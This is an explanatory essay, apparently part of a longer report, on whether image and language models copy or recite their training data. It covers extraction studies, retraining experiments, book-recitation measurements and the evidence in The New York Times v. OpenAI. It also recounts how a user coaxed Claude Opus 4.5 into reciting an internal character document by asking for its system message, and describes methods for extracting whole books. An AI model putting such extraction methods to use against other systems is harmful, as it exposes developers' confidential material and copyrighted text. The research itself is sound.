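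The scrawls are good evidence that the model trained on signed pictures, but hardly any evidence of which painters signed them. Many painters sign in a bottom corner, and although each signature is different, the model reproduces what they share, a few thin strokes in roughly the same place. The same scrawls would have appeared if a particular painter's work had been missing from the training data, so the likelihood ratio for that painter is about 1, as it was for the photograph of the lighthouse.

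Lensa's scrawls also don't show that any portrait is an altered copy of a signed painting. A model can add a signature to a new portrait for the same reason it can add a watermark to an alien landscape. This doesn't answer the artists' complaint, since their work may well have been in the training data. To show that it was, they would need other evidence, such as a search of the list of training pictures, which was public for Stable Diffusion.

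A painter's legible signature, by contrast, would suggest that the data contained many works signed by that painter, or many copies of one, because the exact shape of a name is very unlikely to arise from averaging other people's signatures.

### How often does Stable Diffusion copy a whole picture?

Diffusion models do sometimes reproduce particular training pictures. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for such copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had access to the training data, and they looked where they expected to find copies:

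1. They picked the 350,000 training pictures with the most duplicates.
2. They used each picture's caption as a prompt 500 times, with different starting noise each time. This gave 175 million generated pictures.
3. They looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 results were nearly identical to each other. Different noise normally leads to different pictures, so such agreement suggests that the model has memorized something.
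4. They compared these results with the training pictures.

The researchers recovered 94 training pictures, as judged by a strict measure of distance between pictures. Checking by eye brought the total to 109. One was a photograph of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced almost exactly, with some noise.

The model copied 109 of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures, or about 0.03%. This rate is more informative than 109 in 175 million, which is misleading because the 109 are distinct training pictures, each of which the model generated repeatedly. The rate is probably much lower for the rest of the training data, which the search did not cover. The search also counted only near-exact copies, so it would have missed a picture that borrowed only a composition or a figure.

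A near-copy is much better evidence that a model trained on a particular picture than a watermark is. The arrangement of a face, a background and the folds of a jacket is so specific that a model would almost never produce it without training on that photograph or a copy of it. The researchers also found the photograph in the training data, so they had both the near-copy and the matching original needed to show extraction.

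Duplicates matter because each one pushes the weights toward the same picture. According to the experts in the Getty case, the pictures that this study found to be reproduced had been duplicated between 200 and 3,000 times. The experts could not say whether a watermark needs a similar number of repetitions to be reproduced.

Duplication is only part of the explanation. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues also trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and extracted 1,280 of them. After they removed near-duplicates and trained again, they could still extract 986. In Imagen, a model from Google, they tried to extract the 500 training pictures least like the others and recovered three, each of which appeared in the training data only once. The same approach recovered none from Stable Diffusion. The experts in the Getty case also named unusual pictures as a likely cause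 of memorization, alongside duplicates and training for too long.

### Two models with no training pictures in common

An experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of how much a generated picture depends on any one training picture when it is not a copy. They trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then gave both models the same starting noise and compared the results.

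| Pictures in each set | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each model nearly reproduces pictures from its own set |
| 1,000 | Each model produces a distorted version of a picture from its own set |
| 100,000 | The two models produce nearly the same picture, which is not in either set |

When each training set had 100,000 pictures, the faces that the two models generated were much more like each other than like anything in the training data. The models also removed noise equally well from new photographs and from those they had trained on, which is another sign that they weren't relying on memorized pictures. The researchers got similar results with pictures of bedrooms and with a different network design.

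This is close to a control experiment for every picture in the first set at once, because the second model was trained on none of them and still generated nearly the same faces. If we swapped the pictures one at a time until the first set became the second, the output would hardly have changed after 100,000 swaps. Individual swaps could have large effects that cancel out, but it is much more likely that a typical swap has almost no effect.

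A generated face that closely resembles a real person in the training data may be weak evidence that the model copied that person's photograph, because a model that had never trained on the photograph might have produced the same face.

The training data as a whole still matters. Both sets came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and both models learned what such photographs have in common. If an agency had stamped its watermark on a third of the collection, both models would presumably have learned to draw it.

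### Does this carry over to commercial models?

The experiment used pictures of only 80 by 80 pixels and a network with 7.6 million weights, while Stable Diffusion has hundreds of millions. Its larger size doesn't necessarily make Stable Diffusion more likely to memorize, since it also trained on far more pictures, and some other differences between the two models matter more.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed near-duplicates before training, which made sense because a duplicate in both sets would have spoiled their comparison. But the copies that Carlini, Hayes and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion were of duplicated pictures, so the Kadkhodaie experiment provides little evidence about the pictures most at risk of being copied.

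The face models also trained on only one kind of image. A general image generator trains on everything from news photos to diagrams of pumps, and may have millions of examples of one subject and a handful of another. For a rare subject, the better comparison could be the face models trained on 100 or 1,000 pictures, not those trained on 100,000. A prompt can make this worse. The face models had no captions, but giving Stable Diffusion the exact caption of an unusual picture may narrow its output to what it learned from that one example.

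The number of training pictures at which copying stops varies. In further tests by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, larger pictures required more training data, though the amount grew more slowly than picture size. Even with 100,000 training faces, some pairs of models that started from the same noise diverged partway and produced different faces.

Whether a model copies its training pictures also depends on how long it trains. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained networks on face datasets of different sizes. The networks took about the same number of steps to generate good faces whatever the size of the dataset, but the number of steps before they began to copy grew in proportion to it. A larger dataset therefore gives developers more time to stop training after the pictures become good and before copying begins. The experiment again used small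 pictures of faces, though, and a picture that appears 1,000 times in the data gets 1,000 times as much training as one that appears once.

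## Does reciting a text prove that the model was trained on it?

An image generator that reproduces a photograph down to the folds of a jacket almost certainly trained on some copy of that photograph. People reason the same way about text. In a completion test, they give a language model the beginning of a passage and check whether it produces the rest. If it does, they conclude that the passage was in its training data.

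If a model recites a long passage that is hard to predict, it was usually trained on that text. This inference is much less reliable when the passage is short or formulaic. Even when the inference is right, it doesn't identify which file the developer used.

### Why a long passage is rarely a coincidence

The standard argument is that a long passage has too many possible continuations for a model to hit on the right one by chance. Unpredictability is measurable in bits: a choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit, and a choice between four has two. The number of plausible continuations is then roughly

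continuations ≈ 2^(bits per token × number of tokens)

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) estimates that a new text should almost never share a run of 23 tokens with the Pile, a public training set of 334 billion tokens. The estimate assumes that 90% of tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of information each, which gives an average of at least 1.6 bits per token.

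At that average, a rough calculation gives about 160 billion possible 23-token continuations, about as many as there are places in the Pile where a match could start. Each further token divides the chance of a coincidence by about three, so the chance that a 50-token run matches anywhere in the Pile by coincidence is around one in seven trillion.

Real text fits this fairly well. Merrill and colleagues took 500 documents written after the Pile was compiled and found that 98% of their 10-token runs did not appear in the Pile. But the longest shared run was 66 tokens, so the assumption about bits doesn't hold everywhere. A software license or a list of American states is almost entirely predictable after the first few words.

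The argument also depends on how likely a model is to produce a passage without having trained on it. Cooper and colleagues want to drop the comparison between a language model and a monkey at a typewriter, which will eventually type out Shakespeare. A language model that has never seen a passage still writes fluent English, so it is far more likely than the monkey to produce the passage. The number of attempts also matters, because one success in three attempts is much stronger evidence of training than one in a million.

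The inference is therefore sound when the passage is several dozen tokens of ordinary prose, the model produces it within a few attempts, and the model couldn't have copied it from the prompt or a web search. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, the model almost never produced a correct 50-token completion of a passage it had not seen.

### Retraining without the text

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the inference directly, by removing texts from the training data and training again:

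1. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens from educational web pages. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The largest model did so for 175,813 sequences.
3. They removed these 50-token sequences from the training data. The mildest filter removed only exact copies. Stricter filters removed every stretch of text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the sequences.
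4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left, and tested them on the same sequences.

| Text removed before retraining | Still completed, 1.6 billion weights | Still completed, 2.8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 50-token copies | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Any 20-token overlap | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Any 10-token overlap | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Any 5-token overlap | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The strictest filter was drastic. It removed about 31% of the training data, yet the new models still completed about 1% of the sequences.

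The test covered only sequences that the original model had already completed, and for about 40% of those, the model didn't need an exact copy. This doesn't mean that models can complete 40% of the texts they have never seen.

The researchers chose sequences that the original model had completed, so its completion rate with exact copies in the data was 100%. The new model, trained without exact copies, completed 40% of them. For texts like these, a completion therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 in favor of the claim that the exact 50-token sequence was in the data. The ratio is about 1 / 0.01 = 100 for the weaker claim that the data contained something sharing a run of at least five tokens with the sequence.

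Both ratios are probably somewhat too high. A second model trained on the full data wouldn't have completed every sequence either, because some of the original completions happened by chance.

### Near-duplicates and patterns

One of the removed sequences came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Many web pages quote the amendment, some with small differences, such as "where in" for "wherein" or a few missing words. An exact search misses these pages, and a model can easily learn the amendment from them.

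Other sequences came from templates. A genealogy website has pages for many surnames, all with the same questions about where the family came from and what its crest looks like. Given the start of the McSweeney page, a model that has learned the template only has to insert "McSweeney" in the right places.

As the filters became stricter, the remaining completions were increasingly simple patterns. With all five-token overlaps removed, they included the alphabet, the ten times table and an alphabetical list of state abbreviations.

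Liu and colleagues found no examples of what they call creative generalization, where a model produces a text that it could neither rebuild from similar texts nor continue as a recognizable pattern. They randomly chose six sequences, two for each of the three milder filters, and found near-duplicates of all six in the training data. The sample was small because the search was resource-intensive. They also checked whether models trained on other data could complete the remaining sequences. These models succeeded more often under stricter filters, as one would expect if the remaining sequences were mostly patterns.

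A completion of 25 tokens is also rather short, only just past the length at which Merrill and colleagues expected coincidental matches to stop. Liu and colleagues report similar results for completions of 50 tokens, but the four percentages they print for that test are identical to those for the 25-token test, so they are probably a copying error.

In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with a model of about 1.5 billion weights and 210 billion tokens of training data. They removed all exact copies of 1,000 sequences from the data, and the retrained model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the sequences were boilerplate, such as the Apache License notice that programmers paste at the top of a file. The notice often includes a year and a copyright holder, so removing one exact version leaves versions with other years and holders in the training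 data.

### Do these results undermine the completion test?

Cooper and colleagues count a text as part of the training data if near-duplicates of it are there. They therefore argue that Liu and colleagues did not really remove the Sixth Amendment, and that a model that completes it has memorized it.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Liu and colleagues themselves describe many of the removed sequences as de facto members of the training data. They mainly object to deciding membership by n-gram overlap, and their experiment is strong evidence that no single choice of n works. With n = 50, the test counts the Sixth Amendment as absent when it is plainly there, and with n = 5 it counts unrelated texts as present.

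The reply from Cooper and colleagues works well for the Sixth Amendment, but less well for the McSweeney page. The pages for other surnames are not copies of that page and may differ from it in many places, while Cooper and colleagues allow at most five differing tokens in 50 in one of their tests. Their comparison with unseen texts helps with templates. If the model can also complete the page for a surname that the website added after training, completing the McSweeney page is not evidence that the page was in the training data.

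A developer might argue that a model learned nothing from copies of a text because a search found no n-gram overlap between the text and the training data, but the experiment undermines this defense. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for existing models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article, and trained the models further on many altered copies of each. None of the copies shared a long run of tokens with the original, yet many of the models could then complete the original, sometimes word for word. Someone who searched this extra training data for n-grams could have concluded that the article was absent, although the altered copies together contained nearly all the information in it. The researchers had to construct these copies, and they did not find a natural dataset with the same effect.

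### Can a model memorize a text it has seen once?

Near-duplicates also make it hard to tell how many times a model must see a text to recite it. Researchers have sometimes found a model reciting a sequence that seems to occur only once in its training data. Huang, Yang and Potts argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that memorization from a single exposure is usually an illusion.

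They studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model produced 32 tokens of it from a prompt of at most 32. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, 94% of the memorized sequences appeared at least once in every five million training examples. The researchers sorted the other 6%, the rare ones, by hand:

| Type | Share | Why the text seems memorized from one exposure |
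|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The wording is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies have different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a pattern, such as numbers in order or a repeated phrase |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns according to a rule given in the prompt |

In some of these cases, the search had missed other copies. In others, the model hadn't memorized the sequence at all. Huang and colleagues could tell because Pythia's developers had saved versions of the model throughout training, and one from before the model reached the sequence could already produce it. An earlier version of the same model is a convenient control, though it has also had less training overall.

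A text that a model really memorized from one exposure would be hard to find this way, because nobody would know to look for it. So the researchers also tried to create such a case. They took 16 passages from web pages published after the Pile was compiled, inserted each one once into the training data of a partly trained model, and continued training for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with pieces of the passage and recorded the longest stretch it continued correctly.

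The result depended on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Each adjustment reflects the average over the batch, so a passage in a batch of 128 accounts for 1/128 of the adjustment. At this batch size, the model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced at most about 12 tokens of a passage. When the researchers shuffled the passages' tokens into nonsense, the models reproduced about five.

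Even 12 tokens probably overstates how much a model memorizes from one exposure in real training. Pythia's batch size was 1,024, which dilutes each passage eight times more. The researchers had also restarted the optimizer, the procedure that uses errors to change the weights, and they note elsewhere that this gives the first few batches too much influence. They conclude that models of this size or smaller are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from a single exposure.

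*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) supports this for ordinary text. The study used two families of models with public training data and an index that gives the exact number of times a sentence appears in each collection. It compared how well a model from each family predicted each sentence. A sentence that is easy to predict is easy for both models, so the comparison removes most of that effect. For five models of 1 to 13 billion weights, exposure at the levels typical of ordinary text had at most a faint effect, with a correlation of about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation and 0 none. Above a thousand copies, the effect increased with model size, but only twelve sentences were common enough to test.

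These findings may not extend to the largest models, which memorize more. But if a model of moderate size recites a long passage of ordinary prose, it has probably seen the passage many times. Often this is because the dataset contained many copies, which makes it harder to say where any one of them came from. A text that occurs only once may also get many exposures if the developer trains on the dataset repeatedly.

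### The work and the copy

A novel can get into training data as a purchased e-book, a pirated file, or quotations in reviews, study guides and fans' posts. If a model recites a paragraph of the novel, that is evidence that it learned the words, but not that it learned them from a particular file. If the data contained 200 copies of the paragraph, the model would almost certainly recite it just as well with 199. The likelihood ratio for any one copy is then about 1, so the recitation is almost no evidence that the data included that copy.

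This matters when an author's complaint is about how the developer got the book. A recited paragraph is hardly better evidence that the developer downloaded a pirated edition than that it used a licensed copy or web pages that quoted the book.

Leaving a document out of the training data often doesn't keep its text out, because the same text appears in other documents. The Pile includes a set of documents reserved for testing models. Merrill and colleagues searched the training portion for the first 1,000 tokens of 500 of these documents. Of these excerpts, 25% shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training portion, and 2.4% appeared there in full. A model trained only on that portion could therefore recite part of a document that had been held out.

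Quotation can also lead to the opposite mistake. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a *Hunger Games* novel published after Llama was trained, quotes "The Raven." If Llama completes one of the quoted lines, a reader might wrongly conclude that it was trained on the novel.

The amount of text that a model recites helps narrow down the source. A model could learn a famous opening line from quotations alone. But Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, which is much harder to explain unless its training data included at least one more or less complete copy, because few people quote the dull parts of a novel. Even so, the length of the recitation doesn't show which copy was used. A misprint that occurs in only one edition, or a notice that a pirate site added to its files, would be better evidence of that. There are also statistical methods for proving that a model was trained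 on particular data.

### The "soul document"

Outsiders rarely find out whether an inference from recitation was correct, but in one case the developer told them. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. Its answers sometimes mentioned a section called "soul_overview". Weiss asked for that section and eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and values, as Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*.

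Language models often make up such documents when people ask for their instructions, and Weiss had seen earlier Claude models do so. But he decided to investigate because he generated the response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, users on Reddit also got snippets with identical wording.

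This consistency was evidence because a model that is inventing a text usually has several reasonable options for the next word, and random sampling picks different ones each time. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 0.99, it would repeat the same 1,000 tokens exactly only about once in 23,000 attempts. Ten nearly identical responses therefore suggest even higher probabilities, which are typical of memorized text and unusual for invented prose.

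But consistency can have other explanations. With greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer every time, whether it is reciting or inventing, so repetition is informative only when sampling is random. A model can also copy a document from its hidden instructions with perfect consistency, without having trained on it. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that Weiss argued the document was in the weights and not in the instructions. The document's length supports this, because figures in Willison (2026), *Claude's new constitution*, imply that the published instructions for Opus 4.5 were under 3,500 tokens, too short to contain a 14,000-token document.

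Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, then confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. This included supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples of the output its developers want. So the main inference was correct, since the long, unusual text that the model recited had been in its training data in some form.

The recitation was inexact, however. Askell said the extracted versions "aren't always completely accurate", though most were "pretty faithful". The full text Weiss published was also a reconstruction, pieced together from several instances of Claude. Its title came from a nickname used at Anthropic, "soul doc", which Claude had evidently picked up, but Askell said this would not be the published name.

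The recitation also couldn't show how Claude had learned the document. In January 2026, Anthropic published a later version as Claude's constitution and explained that Claude uses it to write many kinds of training data, including material that helps Claude learn the constitution. If Anthropic was already doing something similar for Opus 4.5, the model may have learned some passages partly from other texts that quoted them. Either way, the experiments of Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude saw the wording many times, although Claude is probably much larger than the models they tested.

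Comparing the extracted text with the published constitution can't show how accurate the extraction was, because Anthropic was still revising the document in December, according to Askell. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens long, two and a half times the length of the text Weiss recovered. Some of the differences may be Claude's errors, and others are changes Anthropic made afterward.

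## If a model recites one passage, how much else can it recite?

Claude Opus 4.5 recited a document of about 14,000 tokens, but people often have only a paragraph or two of recited text and want to know how much more the model could produce. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measures how much of whole books models can recite. Most models can recite very little of most books, but a few can recite some books almost from beginning to end. These results don't fully support either side in the lawsuits the paper describes, where developers tend to say that their models learn only statistical patterns and the authors suing them describe the models as giant copying machines.

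### How to measure extraction

Researchers usually start with a text they know was in the training data. They split it into a prefix, which they use as the prompt, and a suffix, which the model should produce. Then they run the model once over the whole text and multiply together the probabilities it gives each correct token of the suffix. The product is the share of attempts in which the model would produce the suffix exactly.

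If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, as in the earlier example, it recites a 50-token suffix about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it recites the suffix about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

Many studies instead generate a single greedy continuation, which always uses the most likely token, and check whether it matches the suffix. This can miss memorized text. Suppose 49 of a suffix's 50 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, but the other has 0.45 and a wrong token in its place has 0.55. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token there, so the continuation never matches. With random sampling, the model would produce the whole suffix in 0.45 × 0.99⁴⁹ of attempts, or more than a quarter.

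A greedy continuation can also exaggerate what users are likely to see. If every correct token has a probability of 0.6, it is always the most likely one, and greedy decoding recites the suffix perfectly. Random sampling would do so only about once in 120 billion attempts.

In practice, greedy decoding seems to miss a lot of memorized text. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tiwari and Suh in which random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leaking training data.

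### 200 books and 14 models

The books study applied the probability method to 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These were base models, which continue a text, not chatbots. The 200 books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several of the models had trained on. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 to include popular books, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

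For each model and book, they followed the same procedure:

1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book. Use 50 as the prompt, and compute the probability of the next 50.
2. Move forward ten characters and repeat, until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages.
3. Count a suffix as extractable if its probability is at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000 attempts. This requires an average of about 0.87 per token.
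4. Calculate coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extractable suffix.

A probability of one in 1,000 is far higher than a model assigns to unfamiliar text. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable suffix had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

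At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The next table shows how coverage of that book and of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* changes when the suffixes must be more probable. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
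| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

*Sandman Slim* is the more typical book. For both large Llama models, coverage was under 2% for most of the 200 books, even at the 0.1% threshold, though it exceeded 10% for many. The researchers could extract almost nothing from David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* with any model. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, covered about 4% and 6%.

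An average across many books can hide how much a model can recite from one of them. When the researchers took random passages from all of Books3, Llama 3.1 70B could recite only about 0.6% of them, but it could recite nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, piece by piece.

Even when coverage is high, a reader could not easily get the book out of the model. The procedure supplies 50 tokens of the real text for every 50 it tries to extract, so anyone using it would already need about half of the book. For the less probable suffixes, they would also have to pick the right continuation out of hundreds of wrong ones.

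### From one passage to a whole book

A model's ability to recite one passage may be weak evidence that it can recite the rest of the book. The seven largest models in the study could all recite the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, although some of them could recite hardly anything else in it. Both parts contain famous quotations that many websites have copied.

How much one recited passage tells us about the rest of a book depends on how the tester chose the passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can recite 90% of the text in one of every 20 books, and 1% of the text in the others. If it recites a randomly chosen passage, the probability that the book is one of the highly memorized ones rises from 5% to about 83%, so the model can probably recite most of the rest of the book too. But if the tester chose a quotation so famous that the model could recite it whether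 or not the book was highly memorized, the probability stays at 5%.

A model that can recite every passage of a book separately might still fail to recite the whole book in one go, because it no longer gets the real text as a prompt for each passage and its errors could accumulate. If each correct token had a probability of 0.9999, random sampling would reproduce 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, without an error only about once in 22,000 attempts.

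The researchers tried this with *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few characters of the first chapter. They used beam search rather than random sampling. Beam search keeps several promising continuations at each step and finally chooses the most probable. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, and its output became part of the prompt for the next 50. The program discarded the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, so from then on the prompt contained only generated text. The researchers intervened only when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. Their program then inserted the next chapter's heading.

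The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marks for italics, though the model occasionally skipped a line. It evidently kept reciting accurately after small errors, presumably because the rest of the prompt still matched the book.

The researchers describe this case as extreme and unrepresentative of most of the books they tested. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues also recovered two copyrighted books almost in full from a commercial model, though most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

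### What makes a text easier to recite?

Repetition in the training data greatly increases memorization. In one experiment that Xiong and colleagues describe, models trained on data with duplicates generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained with the duplicates removed. Another experiment found that memorization grows more than proportionally with the number of copies. Repetition probably explains why the most memorized books are often very popular ones, since people quote and repost them. But the books study did not count how often each book appeared in the training data, so it can't separate repetition from other causes.

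Larger models usually memorize more. Llama 3.1 70B could recite most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while the version with 8 billion weights could recite much less. Newer Llama models also generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. At the 1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered 91% of *Harry Potter*, while Llama 1 65B, which also trained on Books3, covered 25%. Developers change many things between versions, so we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

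According to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, models also tend to forget examples from early in training unless they see them again, so they are more likely to have memorized text from the later stages.

Longer prompts also reveal more. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A failed attempt with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a passage. But longer prompts don't make everything extractable. Coverage leveled off for most of the books the researchers tested this way, and for *Great Big Beautiful Life* it stayed at zero, apart from the copyright notice.

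### The recited articles in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The choice of examples has been a central issue in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. In December 2023, The New York Times (2023) sued OpenAI and Microsoft and attached an exhibit with 100 of its articles that OpenAI's GPT-4 had partly recited. For each example, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part of an article, and the model's continuation contained long stretches identical to the rest of the article.

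OpenAI objected that The New York Times had used "deceptive prompts" to get ChatGPT to reproduce its articles (The Verge, *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*). It also accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT. The Times replied that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024).

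The newspaper's method is essentially the prefix-and-suffix test that researchers use. The opening of an article doesn't contain the rest of it, so a long, exact continuation is good evidence that GPT-4 had memorized that text, even if the prompt was unusual. OpenAI's objection is relevant to whether ordinary users would get the same result, but it doesn't rebut this evidence.

The exhibit also can't show how many articles GPT-4 could recite, because the newspaper selected the examples. If the newspaper tried only 100 articles and all 100 worked, GPT-4 could probably recite most of the archive, but if it took a million tries to find those 100, the rate would be one in 10,000. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make the newspaper hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026).

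In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the case continue. He ruled that the examples, together with widely publicized instances, made it plausible that ChatGPT's users had infringed copyright, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). Plausibility is a low standard, because at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

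By then other publishers had also sued. In September 2026 all sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial, including whether training on the articles was fair use, a US legal defense that allows some copying without permission. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November.

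Recitation is no longer the main evidence that the articles were in the training data, because the publishers' experts have compared the articles with the data directly. By OpenAI's account, they found 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in the case, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). OpenAI now uses the rarity of recitation to support its fair use defense. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) lists these results:

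| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim recitations |
| OpenAI's expert used prompts about 710 random works and got over 68,000 outputs | No recitations |
| OpenAI's expert used over 9,400 prompts designed to force recitation of 19 works | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Three publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some with non-public models | Partial recitation of under 2.6% of works, averaging under 4.4% of each |

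These figures are good evidence that ChatGPT rarely recites news articles in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about how many articles the models can recite. Most conversations have nothing to do with a particular article, so the first result depends mainly on what people ask. Even that rate would mean 1,200 recitations in a billion conversations.

The test of 710 works is limited in a different way, because it could miss many works that the models can recite. If the models could recite one in 500 of the works in the case, that would be more than 20,000 works, yet a random sample of 710 would include none of them about a quarter of the time. A question about an article is also less likely to produce a recitation than a prompt that quotes its opening.

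The publishers' own experiment is the most informative of the four. It suggests that the 100 articles in the exhibit were far from typical, since 250 million prompts produced only partial recitations of a small share of the works. But an average of 4.4% could include some articles that a model recites at length, just as Llama's low average for Books3 includes *1984*.

The publishers also dispute the sample of 20 million conversations. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations and replacing more than 1.7 million of those selected for the sample. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages. If so, the sample could understate how often ChatGPT copies articles. But text copied from a retrieved page is not evidence of memorization, so this bias matters less for judging what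 the models can recite from their weights.

A filter that blocks recited passages could hide memorization, because it leaves fewer recitations in the logs without changing the model's weights. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced such a filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

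## What does recitation reveal about how the text is held inside the model?

When a model recites a long passage that was not in its prompt, its weights must encode the passage in some form. The passage may sit in an identifiable set of weights that someone could delete like a file. Or the weights may hold only a few cues specific to the passage, with the model rebuilding the rest from its general knowledge of language.

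A recited passage would look the same whether the model stores it in a few weights or rebuilds it, so researchers have to change something inside the model to tell which is happening. If the passage is stored in a few weights, deleting them should stop the model from reciting it, whatever the prompt, without harming its other abilities. If the model rebuilds the passage, deleting a few weights should either leave some prompts that still produce it or damage other abilities too.

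### Swapping activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, from the activations that the layer below produced for that token and earlier ones. An interchange intervention replaces one activation with an activation from a different text, to test whether the model needed the original. Huang and colleagues used this method on Pythia models that recited passages the researchers had inserted into the training data:

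1. Give the model the opening words of a passage, followed by whatever it has recited so far.
2. Give the same model a random text, and record its activation at one layer and one position within the opening.
3. Run the recitation again, but overwrite the activation at that layer and position with the recorded one.
4. Check whether the model still produces the right next token.
5. Repeat with other random texts, and for every layer and every position in the opening.

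If the next token changes, it depended on the activation that the researchers replaced. Each recited token gets a score:

dependence on the opening = 1 − share of swaps the token survives at the most damaging location

If a token survives only 10% of the swaps at that location, its score is 0.9. (The formula as printed picks the least damaging location. This must be a slip, because the researchers also state that the first recited token always scores 1.)

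Only some of the recited tokens depended on the opening words, and their share fell as the recitation went on. Other tokens depended on nearby text in ways that resemble grammar. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one, and an object depended on its verb. No single activation in the opening carried the whole passage. These results come from 50 passages and a model with 160 million weights, and the researchers saw similar patterns in a model with 6.9 billion.

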